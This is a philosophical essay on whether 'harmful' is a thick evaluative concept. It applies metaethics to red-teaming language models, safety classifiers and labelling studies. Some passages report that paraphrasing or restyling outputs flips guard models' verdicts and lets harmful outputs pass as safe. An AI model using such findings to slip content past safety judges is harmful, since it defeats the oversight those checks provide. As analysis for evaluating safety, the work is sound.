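McDowell concludes that the meaning of a thick word doesn't consist of a factual part and an evaluative part. He thinks the outsider can despise the community's values but must at least try to make sense of them. Bernard Williams, who endorsed the argument, thought an anthropologist would have to grasp the point of the word imaginatively.

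Suppose that someone who has no idea why people mind being swindled studies a moderation team's past verdicts. The team flagged an email designed to trick people out of their bank passwords, but passed a training slide for bank staff that showed the same email in full. She now has to predict the verdict on a crime novel in which a character sends it. If McDowell is right, she can't do so reliably, because the email is the same each time and she doesn't know what else to look for. (A classifier trained on the team's labels may be the closest thing to such an outsider in practice.)

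The argument against the two-part analysis depends mostly on the claim that the outsider would fail, because the other premise only states what the analysis implies. Hare denied that she would fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought she could notice how new cases resemble old ones and so learn a purely descriptive concept that covers the same things as "chaste" without the praise. In the moderation example, she might notice that the team passes the email whenever the surrounding text presents it as a specimen or as fiction. McDowell's followers reply that the relevant resemblances are themselves evaluative, so she would miss them.

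Philosophers also use the argument to argue for the stronger conclusion that thick words have no separable parts of any kind. The claim that a split would let the outsider succeed matters more here, because it must hold for every possible way of dividing a word's meaning, whereas McDowell considered only one.

He also argued that no set of general principles can capture moral judgements. Elstein and Hurka reply that if this is true, it is as true of "wrong" as of "cruel", so it doesn't show whether "cruel" contains "wrong". It would still be a problem for anyone drafting a safety policy, because no list of rules would cover every harmful output.

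### Separability, descriptive equivalence and shapelessness

McDowell's argument is about descriptive equivalence, the thesis that some purely non-evaluative description picks out exactly the things a thick term covers. If McDowell's outsider would fail, there is no such description for her to learn, and descriptive equivalence is false. But this doesn't refute separability, the thesis that the evaluative and descriptive aspects of a thick term are distinct parts that can in principle be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers who think it does have misstated the case.

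In the phrase "good knife", "knife" describes and "good" evaluates. Someone who knew only what a knife is couldn't pick out the good ones. The phrase would still have these two parts even if no neutral description fitted all good knives and nothing else. "Cruel" and "harmful" might likewise combine a description and an evaluation, but in a single word.

Conversely, someone could hold that "chaste" has a single, indivisible evaluative meaning but happens to cover the same things as some neutral description, much as "water" and "H2O" cover the same stuff. The Internet Encyclopedia points out that McDowell's argument would also count against this view, even though its supporters don't think thick words have parts.

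Shapelessness is the thesis that no non-evaluative similarity unifies the things an evaluative term covers. It would explain why the outsider fails, since there would be no neutral pattern for her to find. Margaret Little supported it with examples of cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave a friend off a guest list by mistake, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap isn't being cruel. She thought nobody could say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin added that the verdict can change repeatedly as details accumulate. Refusing to share chocolate with a child might be cruel, but kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder.

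Harmful outputs look just as miscellaneous. A recipe for nerve gas, a forged reference and a strict diet plan for an anorexic teenager have little in common as text. A red team could describe its harmful outputs neutrally by listing them all, but McDowell's point was that even a very long list may not show how to classify the next case.

These examples make shapelessness plausible but don't prove it. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend is Kirchin's, that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that it might not be.

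He also argues that examples like Little's don't have much to do with evaluation. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in independent terms, and specifying which experiences are painful seems to require the concept of pain, yet he doesn't regard "painful" as evaluative. If he is right, red teams can't infer that harm is a matter of values just because nobody can define it without using "harmful" or a related word. Harm might be a natural category that resists definition, as pain may be.

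### Two parts without a matching description

Several philosophers accept that the outsider would fail but still think that thick words have separable parts. These views are easiest to combine if Väyrynen is right that the evaluation comes from how people use the word, because it is then separate from the word's meaning. Others think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning but also helps determine what the word applies to.

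Stephan Burton suggested in 1992 that a thick word means "good" or "bad" because of "some particular instance" of a description. A selfish act, for example, is bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Putting oneself first isn't always selfish. Someone who benefits herself when she could have given the same benefit to each of two other people might not be selfish, but might be if she could have given it to each of seven.

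Burton's analysis fits the dispute over safer injection rather well. Suppose that a reply about drugs is harmful if a particular instance of giving procedural detail makes it bad. The replies that Anthropic's evaluation flagged contained procedural detail. The nurse at the needle exchange can agree that they did but deny that giving it was bad in these instances.

The analysis is weak because it does not specify which instances count. Burton thought nobody could, even in principle, name a narrower property that all the relevant instances share and the others lack. If people recognise those instances only because they already understand "selfish", the analysis's account of what "selfish" means is circular.

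Elstein and Hurka think that there always is such a property but that the word leaves it open. On their "open" pattern, as one might call it, a negative thick word means roughly this:

> x is bad, and x has some properties of a general type A that make anything that has them bad. The word specifies the type but not the properties.

Their main example is a positive one, "distributively just", for which the type is the properties that a distribution has as a distribution. Somebody who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" is misusing the phrase, because helping a stranger isn't a distribution. But an egalitarian, who thinks just distributions are equal, and someone who thinks they should match people's merits both use it correctly. On the two-part analysis they would mean different things by "just", so they couldn't disagree about whether it applied to a particular tax system. On the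 open pattern they mean the same thing and disagree about which properties make a distribution good. This is an attractive result for "harmful", because the nurse and Anthropic's graders do seem to disagree about harm rather than merely use the word in different senses.

Jonathan Dancy criticised an earlier analysis of this type by Allan Gibbard. He couldn't understand how a word could have "not enough descriptive meaning" to settle what it covers, since any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka give what seems a complete answer. They agree that the descriptive part of "distributively just", on its own, would cover all distributions. But only some distributions are just, and picking those out requires judging which are good.

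Virtue words such as "courageous" need a different treatment, because calling an act courageous involves two evaluations, one of the act and one of the goods it aims at. On Elstein and Hurka's "embedded" pattern, a courageous act is good because somebody accepts harm, or a risk of it, to achieve goods that outweigh the harm, and any such act is good for that reason. The Spartans who held the pass at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than the lives lost. Someone who dies because he won't hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. The description of the act includes a judgement of what Greek civilisation or a nickel is worth, and people can make that judgement without having any view about courage.

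On Brent Kyle's "expansion view", a thick concept is a thin, evaluative one with description added, much as context expands "Chuck is ready" into "ready to party" or "ready for work". He analyses "admirable" as "worthy" with "of admiration" added, and "kind" as roughly "good to someone as an end". "Harmful" suits this treatment better than most thick words, since many people would explain it as "bad for someone". But such sketches are rather loose. Kyle's sketch of "courageous", "true to a good cause despite risk", also fits plenty of reckless acts, and "bad for someone" fits an accurate restaurant review that drives away the owner's customers.

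### The case for inseparability

Inseparabilists think that a thick concept is a single evaluative concept with no thin one inside it. Williams argued that if thick concepts had two parts, we could always produce a second concept that picked out the same things with no evaluative force, and he saw no reason to expect such a concept to exist. This is McDowell's argument again, and separabilists who have given up descriptive equivalence can agree that there is no reason to expect one.

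Hilary Putnam relied more on examples. He rejected the suggestion that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causes deep suffering". Before anaesthetics, every operation caused great pain, but the surgeons weren't normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a young person so that their talent comes to nothing may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam took these cases to show that fact and value are entangled in the word.

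Elstein and Hurka reply that the example of the surgeons shows only that cruelty depends on motive, so the description should mention wanting the pain for its own sake or being indifferent to it. For the corrupted youth, they replace "pain" with "evil", so the act is cruel if wasting a great talent is an evil or deprives somebody of a great good. This deals with both examples, but a description that contains the word "evil" is no longer neutral. So Putnam may be right that nobody can apply "cruel" without evaluating, even if he is wrong that it can't be divided.

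Experiments on ordinary speakers don't settle the matter either. Willemsen and Reuter found in 2020 that people tended to hear a contradiction when a speaker called someone rude and then took the criticism back. They thought this might seem to support inseparability, but a separabilist who puts the evaluation in the word's meaning would predict the same result. "He is a bachelor, but I'm not saying he's unmarried" also sounds contradictory, even though "bachelor" divides easily into "unmarried" and "man".

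Kirchin admits that he has no decisive argument for inseparability. According to *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, a review of his 2017 book in the journal *Mind*, he defends it as the view that makes better sense of thick concepts. On his version, "courageous" is as purely evaluative as "good" but more specific.

The main objection to all these views is that they don't make clear how one meaning can be both evaluative and descriptive. Separabilists can easily explain this, because they think one part of the meaning evaluates and the other describes. Inseparabilists can't say that the whole meaning does both, at least if "descriptive" just means "not evaluative", because that would be a contradiction. They have to explain what "cruel" shares with "bad" and what it shares with "red". The similarity to "red" is fairly easy to explain, since both words seem to pick out a property and both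 are far more specific than "bad". It is harder to explain what "cruel" shares with "bad" without making "bad" part of the meaning of "cruel".

Dancy answers that thick and thin concepts both have practical relevance built in. Further facts explain why water matters to someone, such as that they are thirsty or lost in a desert. Courage needs no such explanation because it is normally something to admire. But some philosophers think that people have reasons to act only when their own motivations supply them, and on that view courage has no more built-in relevance than water. Williams held this view, which makes it awkward to combine his position with Dancy's.

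Debbie Roberts tries to define evaluative properties directly. On her account, they are intrinsically linked to human concerns, many different lower-level features can bring them about, and none of those features guarantees them. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing that lying is wrong may meet all three conditions, even though whether someone believes it is a psychological fact.

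Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare "brutal" and "bad" with "red" and "coloured". All red things are coloured, but we can't define "red" as "coloured" plus some other feature, because only redness distinguishes red from other colours. If "brutal" is related to "bad" in the same way, it can inherit its practical relevance from "bad" without having "bad" as a component. This seems the best of the three answers, but it is less convincing for "harmful" than for "brutal". We can say quite a lot about how harmful outputs differ from outputs that are bad because they are dull or ungrammatical, starting with the fact that harmful outputs are likely to leave somebody worse off.

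### Can critics attack an inseparable concept?

Blackburn thinks inseparability would also make it impossible to criticise a bad concept. His example is "cute", as applied to adult women. In his account, people who use it are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, men with admiration or desire and women with envy or emulation. Blackburn argues that a critic has to separate the appearance from these responses to say that it doesn't deserve them.

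The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests an answer to Blackburn's worry. Even an inseparable concept can imply a general description, so an inseparabilist can accept that "cute" has to do with looking infantile and unthreatening, while denying that this description captures everything descriptive in the word. She can then object that no specific feature of that general type makes admiration of an adult woman appropriate. Similarly, people who think that moderators use "toxic" to police blunt speech could grant that the word has to do with hostile or abrasive language, and argue that nothing about mere bluntness merits removal. Inseparabilists still have to fit this answer into their account of how thick words evaluate, but the worry doesn't look fatal.

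### Writing out "harmful completion"

Wan and colleagues had one of their authors label responses by hand, and she counted an attack as successful if the response was a "harmful completion" of the request. On the open pattern, the phrase could mean:

> The response is bad, and it has properties, concerning what it gives the user to help fulfil the request, that make any response that has them bad.

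On the embedded pattern, it could mean:

> The response is bad because it fulfils the request in a way likely to have bad effects that outweigh any good it does, and any response like that is bad for the same reason.

In the embedded version, evils have to be weighed against goods, as they are in Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage. Otherwise a scathing but accurate restaurant review would count as harmful just because the owner loses money.

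The table applies both patterns to the three test responses and marks the questions that an evaluator could answer only by evaluating.

| Response | What the evaluator can establish without evaluating | Evaluation needed on the open pattern | Evaluation needed on the embedded pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline about a pizza-powered Tesla | The model wrote a false headline, as asked, and noted that it was false | Is writing fake news on request bad in itself, or only if someone might believe it? | Is mockery an evil for the company, and does the joke outweigh it? |
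| Sauce recipe in place of a bomb | The model agreed to help but gave no bomb-making instructions | Is agreeing to help bad even if the help is useless? | None, since the request is unfulfilled |
| Pirates demanding underwear | The model wrote a false story that hardly anyone would believe | Is an unbelievable story bad because the user asked for fake news? | Is a crude or threatening scene an evil for its readers? |

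The sauce recipe comes closest to a case that facts alone can settle. On the embedded pattern, an evaluator only needs to know that the recipe won't help anyone build a bomb. On the open pattern, she must first decide whether just agreeing to help gives the user something "towards fulfilling the request". The phrase is vague on this point, and Elstein and Hurka find similar vagueness in many thick concepts. If agreement doesn't count, the response is a failure whatever anyone thinks of it, and the annotator also judged it a failure. If agreement does count, someone has to judge whether a willing but useless answer is bad.

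The verdict on the pirate story depends as much on the type of property being judged as on the evaluation. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool both flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier, another model trained to judge responses, treated it as parody. Under the open pattern above, flagging the story for violence misuses "harmful completion", because the user had asked for fake news and the violence did not help provide it. It would be like calling a distribution "just" on the grounds that generous people brought it about. The better explanation is that these tools apply a different concept. Wan and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3 as judging whether the text itself is unsafe.

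A fourth response would separate the two patterns more sharply. Suppose a model earnestly tries to explain how to make a bomb, but its method wouldn't work. On the embedded pattern, this is probably not a harmful completion, because it is unlikely to cause any evil, except perhaps to the user. On the open pattern, it may be one, if trying to help make a bomb is enough to make a response bad. Under the annotator's guideline, it counts as a success. For weapons and other severe requests, steps towards the goal are enough even if they aren't fully functional, whereas fake news must plausibly cause harm. The guideline therefore fits the open pattern better, with one bad-making property for bombs and another for fake news.

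### Which outputs the word covers

Separating the factual part of "harmful" from the evaluation doesn't make the word neutral in application, because non-evaluative features may still not settle which outputs it covers. Burton, Elstein and Hurka, and Kyle all defend separability, but on each of their analyses the evaluative part helps determine which outputs are harmful. To show that "harmful" is neutral in application, one has to defend descriptive equivalence, as Hare did. This is the claim that some non-evaluative description covers exactly the same outputs. Defending it requires explaining how McDowell's outsider, who doesn't grasp the word's evaluative point, could apply it correctly to new cases.

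Nobody has proved that she would fail. The evidence for shapelessness consists of suggestive examples, and a neutral pattern might exist without being part of what "harmful" means. For instance, a utilitarian may think that an output is harmful exactly when it can be expected to lower people's total happiness, and happiness may be purely psychological. If both claims are true, the boundary of "harmful" is neutral. But an evaluator could be confident that she had found that boundary only after deciding that the utilitarian is right about what is bad, so she would still have to make a value judgement.

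Narrow categories leave more room for neutrality. Chemistry and engineering can settle whether a response "contains a working method for making a bomb", even if they can't settle whether it is "harmful". Nearly everyone agrees that such methods are dangerous to hand out, so a red team that tests only for them may not notice that it has made an evaluation until it has to judge the joke headline or the advice on injecting drugs.

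Elstein and Hurka also distinguish what a speaker would apply a word to from what the word actually covers, a distinction McDowell and Williams sometimes blur. Predicting which outputs Anthropic's graders will call harmful requires knowing what the graders disapprove of, which is a fact about them that someone who thinks they are far too strict can learn as well as anyone. Whether those outputs really are harmful depends on whether the graders disapprove of the right things.

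## Does a classifier that learns harm labels show that harm is a factual category?

Software already predicts verdicts of harm. Developers train a classifier such as Llama Guard 3 on outputs that people have labelled, then test it on labelled outputs it wasn't trained on. If it does much better than chance, something in the text must correlate with the label "unsafe", and the classifier has learned to detect it without anyone explaining why people object to harms such as fraud.

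This suggests an argument that "harmful" is neutral in application:

1. A classifier has only the text of an output to go on, and it doesn't evaluate anything.
2. It predicts people's harm labels on new outputs.
3. It could not do so unless the outputs that people label harmful shared some pattern in their text.
4. Therefore a non-evaluative pattern picks out the harmful outputs.

If the argument works, McDowell was wrong to think an outsider would fail, and a red team could sort outputs by harm much as a librarian sorts books by language.

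### Jackson, Pettit and Smith on patterns

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith gave an earlier version of this argument, about people rather than classifiers. They were arguing against moral particularists, who deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). On one common reading, particularists also accept that moral words are shapeless.

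Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from how new facts change people's verdicts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides the act was right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case before criticising it. People learn a word like "game" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to games they have never come across, so they must have picked up on something that games share. Perhaps every game has at least one feature from a longish list, rather than all games having the same one. Chess and tennis both have winners, for example, while tennis and catch both involve a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the same must be true of moral words.

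Jay Garfield objected that people could learn such a pattern only if it were short and clear, and hardly anyone has tried to state one for "game". Classifiers weaken this objection. They routinely learn patterns that nobody can write down, so a pattern can be learnable without being short.

Tsu describes two theories of how people could apply a concept to new cases without relying on a common feature. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. John Horty thinks that people reason with defaults, such as "birds fly", and drop them when they learn that the bird is a penguin. A classifier might do something similar and flag whatever resembles a typical harmful output. But this doesn't help McDowell much, because an outsider could also use the typical cases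 and the resemblances to them if these are non-evaluative. A red team that wants neutral verdicts needs only a neutral way of sorting outputs, whether or not the harmful ones all share a feature.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts were just a "mess" at the natural level, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. Tsu replies that people consistently apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. "Either jadeite or nephrite" covers all jade, but he regards such a description as trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both sides generally agree that a huge either-or description full of irrelevant detail wouldn't count as a moral principle because it explains nothing.

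The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a classifier could learn to recognise jade from photographs by learning each one separately. A jeweller might find the classifier useful, but it wouldn't show that jade is one kind of stuff, and it wouldn't help identify a third mineral if people started calling that jade too. A harm classifier may be in the same position. It could learn to spot nerve-gas recipes, forged references and extreme diet plans without learning anything that would help it recognise a new kind of harmful output.

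Tsu's last reply, taken from McDowell's own work, is that what right acts share may be the way people with a certain form of life respond to them. In Tsu's example, an elderly Chinese man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they have in common without understanding why people call them filial piety. On this view, a harm classifier learns to predict how people respond. Something in the text must still correlate with those responses, but the correlation only has to hold for the kinds of outputs in the classifier's training and test sets.

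### Predicting labels and knowing what is harmful

Descriptive equivalence is a claim about every case a word covers, and Väyrynen includes possible cases as well as actual ones. A test set is a small sample, usually from the same source as the training set. A classifier could do well on it by treating requests for bank passwords as a sign of fraud, and then wrongly flag a training slide for bank staff that quotes one. So even if all the labels are correct, predicting them is weak evidence that the classifier has found the pattern behind them.

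The labels may also be wrong. If the labellers are too strict about drugs, a classifier that matches them perfectly will be too strict too. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) shows how closely a classifier can follow the policy behind its labels. The researchers trained image classifiers under policies ranging from one that counts every image as safe to one that counts only minimal, uncontroversial content as safe. The classifier trained on the most permissive policy labelled every image safe and scored 0% on every other policy. The one trained on the strictest policy did much worse on the two most permissive policies. QwenGuard, an existing classifier, scored 84.6 on its developers' own benchmark but only 43.6 and 36.0 on others. The researchers blame overfitting to its labellers' style and policy assumptions.

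A classifier's success in learning a set of labels doesn't show that the labels correctly identify harmful images. Classifiers can learn labels from policies that disagree about the same image, and that image can't be both harmful and harmless. Each policy may well correspond to a non-evaluative pattern, but somebody still has to decide which policy, if any, correctly separates harmful images from harmless ones.

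The argument doesn't beg the question just because the labels come from insiders, people who already care about harm. McDowell's outsider can also study the insiders' past verdicts, and he thought she would still go wrong on new cases. The insiders' help matters only if the classifier continues to need it. If developers need new labels from people whenever a new kind of output appears, the classifier hasn't learned to classify new cases without them.

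### Is a language model an outsider?

A language model that judges outputs from a short prompt is a poor example of an outsider, even though it may need few labels or none. It has learned from a vast amount of text in which people condemn, excuse and argue about harm, and most of what an outsider fails to understand about the word is probably discussed there. If the model judges well, McDowell can say that it has learned the insiders' point of view. The same applies to Llama Guard 3, a language model with further training on safety labels.

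Some researchers want AI systems to become insiders in this sense. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences don't capture the "thick" content of their values. They recommend that AI systems learn what evaluative concepts mean instead of just inferring what people want from their choices.

It is unclear how well current models have learned these concepts. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tests whether models distinguish different kinds of good. The researchers took 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. They asked models to rate the 68 sentences from −10 to +10 for morality and for grammar. A second set varied moral and economic value in the same way. Some models conflated the different kinds of good. A model that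 rated a threat as less harmful because it was well written would not have learned what "harmful" means, even if its labels usually matched human ones. People may make this mistake too.

### Reworded and unfamiliar outputs

Classifiers often change their verdicts when only the wording changes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which are classifiers that developers use to filter a chatbot's responses. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 out of 1 for safety. It scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe, although both sentences are refusals.

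Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each response, and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the responses that a guard model had confidently called safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe, depending on the guard model. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning enough to justify a different verdict. But the effect is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found similar problems with commonly used safety judges. With changes such as a different writing style, the share of harmful outputs that a judge passed as safe rose by up to 24 percentage points.

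Outputs produced under attack are even harder for software to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 such outputs from several models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The researchers checked 90 of the outsourced labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an output was harmful. So people could apply the criterion fairly consistently to outputs that the automated judges often misclassified.

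This looks like the failure McDowell predicted, but the test was unusually hard for the judges. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The labellers also considered whether the model was trying to comply, so bomb instructions that wouldn't work could count as harmful. A judge that had learned to look for working instructions would disagree with the labellers even if it applied its own criterion perfectly.

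Better training also reduces some of these failures. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give the same score to every paraphrase of a response, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. The results were more mixed for writing styles that weren't in the training set. Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian changed their verdicts less often on responses they had confidently called unsafe, but more often on those they had confidently called safe. *UniGuard* (2026) reports progress with a small guard model that judges several kinds of input. One part of its training teaches it to represent them in a shared way, and another corrects its confidence. Without these two parts, its average score fell by about 13 points on a 100-point measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

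Failures like these are weak evidence about harm. If rewording a refusal changes a classifier's verdict, the classifier has misread the sentence, which is a more basic mistake than failing to see why harm matters. A better test of McDowell's claim would use cases where the classifier reads the text correctly but also needs to understand the point of the word "harm", such as the crime novel that quotes a fraudulent email. Even then, failure might only mean that the classifier needed more examples.

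People may fail on strange cases too. In a dispute described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that moral judgement could be reliable across a full range of new situations only if morally relevant features worked in regular, principled ways. Some of their critics reply that moral wisdom is a more limited skill, which can break down in completely new circumstances. If the critics are right, occasional breakdowns don't show that a classifier lacks the skill that people have.

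The same trouble may arise with words that aren't evaluative. If Väyrynen is right about "painful", that word might be as hard for a classifier to learn as "harmful", and we could learn nothing about values from the classifier's failures.

A classifier that never made a mistake wouldn't settle whether harm is a factual category either. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was not a natural property, but he allowed that all good things, and nothing else, might increase utility. Similarly, the classifier would give us a neutral way to find harmful outputs, but harm could still be something more than the pattern it used.

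### Labelling facts and judging violations

A red team could try to keep evaluation out of the labels by asking people only whether certain features are present and using a program to work out the verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this produces the same verdicts as asking people for them directly.

The researchers made up four sets of rules, each forbidding three features, and collected 2,000 photographs or online comments for each set. An item breaks the rules if it has any of the three features. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Some, the descriptive group, said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rules. Others, the normative group, read the rules, said whether the item broke them, and then said which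 features justified their answer. Every item received labels from twenty people in each group.

| Rules | Forbidden features | Extra violations in the descriptive group |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
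| Dogs in flats | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For all four sets of rules, the descriptive group's answers implied more violations than the normative group reported, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The normative group was also less likely to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the descriptive group disagreed with the rest.

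The researchers tested whether the answers differed because the normative group knew more about the context, since "high skin exposure" may mean one thing for an office and another for a night out. They told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school, but still asked only about the features. This group's answers also differed significantly from the normative group's. For the meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the original descriptive group's.

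Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the normative group's verdicts. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and flagged more items that the normative group had passed. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.12%.

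The image models are closer to McDowell's outsider than any language model, because they were previously trained on photographs of objects, not on people's arguments about right and wrong. They still predicted violations better after training on people's verdicts. This somewhat supports the argument from learnability, although the models may have learned little more than to flag fewer items.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement is "a holistic process" that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. Their results don't establish that description and evaluation are inseparable, however. The descriptive group was probably doing some evaluating already, since "aggressive" and "obscene" are arguably thick words, which describe and evaluate at once. The normative group only had to make a conformity claim about whether an item broke a rule.

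A separabilist can easily explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people give the benefit of the doubt in close calls because wrongly reporting a violation could hurt somebody, while a wrong description is just a mistake. If this is right, both groups may mean the same thing by "large dog", but the normative group wants a clearer case before saying that a dog breaks the rules. An inseparabilist could accept the same explanation, so the study doesn't favour either side.

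The results are a more serious problem for the practical plan of collecting neutral facts and deriving verdicts from them. A red team that did this might report more outputs as harmful than its labellers would if asked directly. How many more is uncertain. The forum comments are the closest of the four to a red team's material, and they showed the smallest share of significant differences. If people are lenient because they don't want to accuse anyone unfairly, they may be less lenient towards a chatbot's output. Nobody seems to have published a replication, with red-team outputs or anything else.

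Researchers still separate facts from verdicts in this way. For *NoRA* (2026), a test of how AI models reason about what to do in scenes filmed from a first-person viewpoint, annotators had to list five to ten facts about each scene before linking them to reasons for action. They were told to avoid thick labels such as "rude" and "irresponsible" when they could describe what was visible instead. This probably keeps some moral judgement out of the list. But the facts had to be "normatively salient", and someone with no idea why rudeness matters wouldn't know which facts those were.

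## Does a written criterion turn the verdict into a plain finding?

A red team can report facts about a model's outputs without settling what harm is if it says only whether they meet a written criterion. It can say "This output breaches clause C" without endorsing the clause, so even someone who thinks the clause is far too strict can accept the verdict. This is probably the best case for neutrality, because it doesn't depend on splitting "harmful" into two parts or on finding a hidden pattern in harmful text.

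### Anaemia and cruelty

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the classic defence of this idea in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, part of a 1961 book. He was answering critics who thought that social scientists cannot describe people without judging them. Leo Strauss, for example, argued that a strictly factual account of the concentration camps, with no mention of cruelty, would read as bitter satire.

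Nagel replied that "value judgement" has two meanings. A physiologist deciding whether an animal is anaemic has to weigh what she knows about it against a somewhat imprecise standard, because a normal number of red blood cells varies with the animal's age and the altitude at which it lives. Nagel calls her decision a characterising value judgement. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable, she makes an appraising one. She can make the first judgement without the second, but she has to judge that the animal is anaemic before she can deplore its anaemia.

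On this view, a grader who decides that an output breaches a clause is only characterising the output. Two physiologists may disagree about whether a borderline blood count indicates anaemia, even if neither has a view on whether anaemia is bad. A defender of neutral verdicts can therefore admit that a clause is vague without admitting that values decide the borderline cases.

Nagel conceded that people who call an action cruel or mercenary are usually both describing and evaluating it. He thought physicists do the same when they call a clock inaccurate or a pump inefficient. But he saw no good reason to think the two judgements can't be separated, even if separating them is awkward. Inseparabilists would disagree about "cruel". A conformity claim avoids that dispute as long as the clause contains no thick words, as with "the output contains a working method for making a bomb".

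### Weber's reader

The sociologist Max Weber proposed a test for findings of this kind in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He wrote that even a Chinese reader would have to accept a correct proof in social science, meaning someone who might have no sense for the ethical ideals of Weber's culture and might reject them. Such a reader should also be able to accept an analysis of what those ideals imply. A red team's list of breaches would pass this test if a libertarian who thinks adults should be free to read anything could go through the same outputs and arrive at the same list.

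Weber asked researchers to keep readers aware of the standards behind each judgement, and to show exactly where the investigator stops and the "evaluating and acting person begins to speak". The logical empiricists, a later movement that wanted to model philosophy on science, held a similar view. According to O'Neill and Uebel (2008), they wanted to remove only unconditional value judgements from social science. They accepted conditional ones, which are about how to achieve a given end, because researchers can test them against evidence.

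Weber also thought that a middle course between political parties was no truer, scientifically, than the most extreme position on either side. Similarly, a red team that builds its criterion from the policies of several AI companies may make it less eccentric than any one company's rules, but averaging the policies won't make it neutral.

### Putting an "if" in front

Conformity claims closely resemble what Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls mixed claims. A mixed claim is empirical, but the definition of one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. For example, "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" presupposes a judgement about what it is for a life to go well. "Safety training reduced the model's harmful outputs" is also a mixed claim.

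A follower of Nagel would make these claims conditional. The first becomes "if well-being is satisfaction with one's life, long commutes are associated with lower well-being", and the second becomes "if an output is harmful when it breaches clause C, safety training reduced harmful outputs". A speaker can assert either conditional without accepting the definition in it.

Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement to the choice of definition. Researchers could borrow a definition from the community they study, but its members will disagree, and any method of settling the disagreement is itself normative. They could report results under every available definition, but there are too many. They could also leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but she thinks this fails because value questions keep coming up during the research, even in small decisions about protocol, and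 because scientists learn about values from facts. For instance, developmental psychologists came to think that attachment matters to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions did to orphans.

In Wan and colleagues' study, one of the researchers labelled 520 responses as a pilot and wrote the criterion based on that experience. What she had seen a model do influenced her view of what should count as a success. She then fixed the wording before labelling the 1,040 responses used in the study, so she couldn't adjust the standard to suit the results.

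Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel* (2023), accepts part of each position. He thinks scientists should state their findings conditionally, but that choosing the condition remains a value judgement. His example is an economist who finds that class is correlated with saving. If she states that she measured class by asking people which class they belong to, nobody will mistake her result for one about occupation. This seems right for red teaming too. Naming the clause doesn't make the choice of clause neutral, but it tells readers what the team found and lets them disagree with the clause without disputing the finding.

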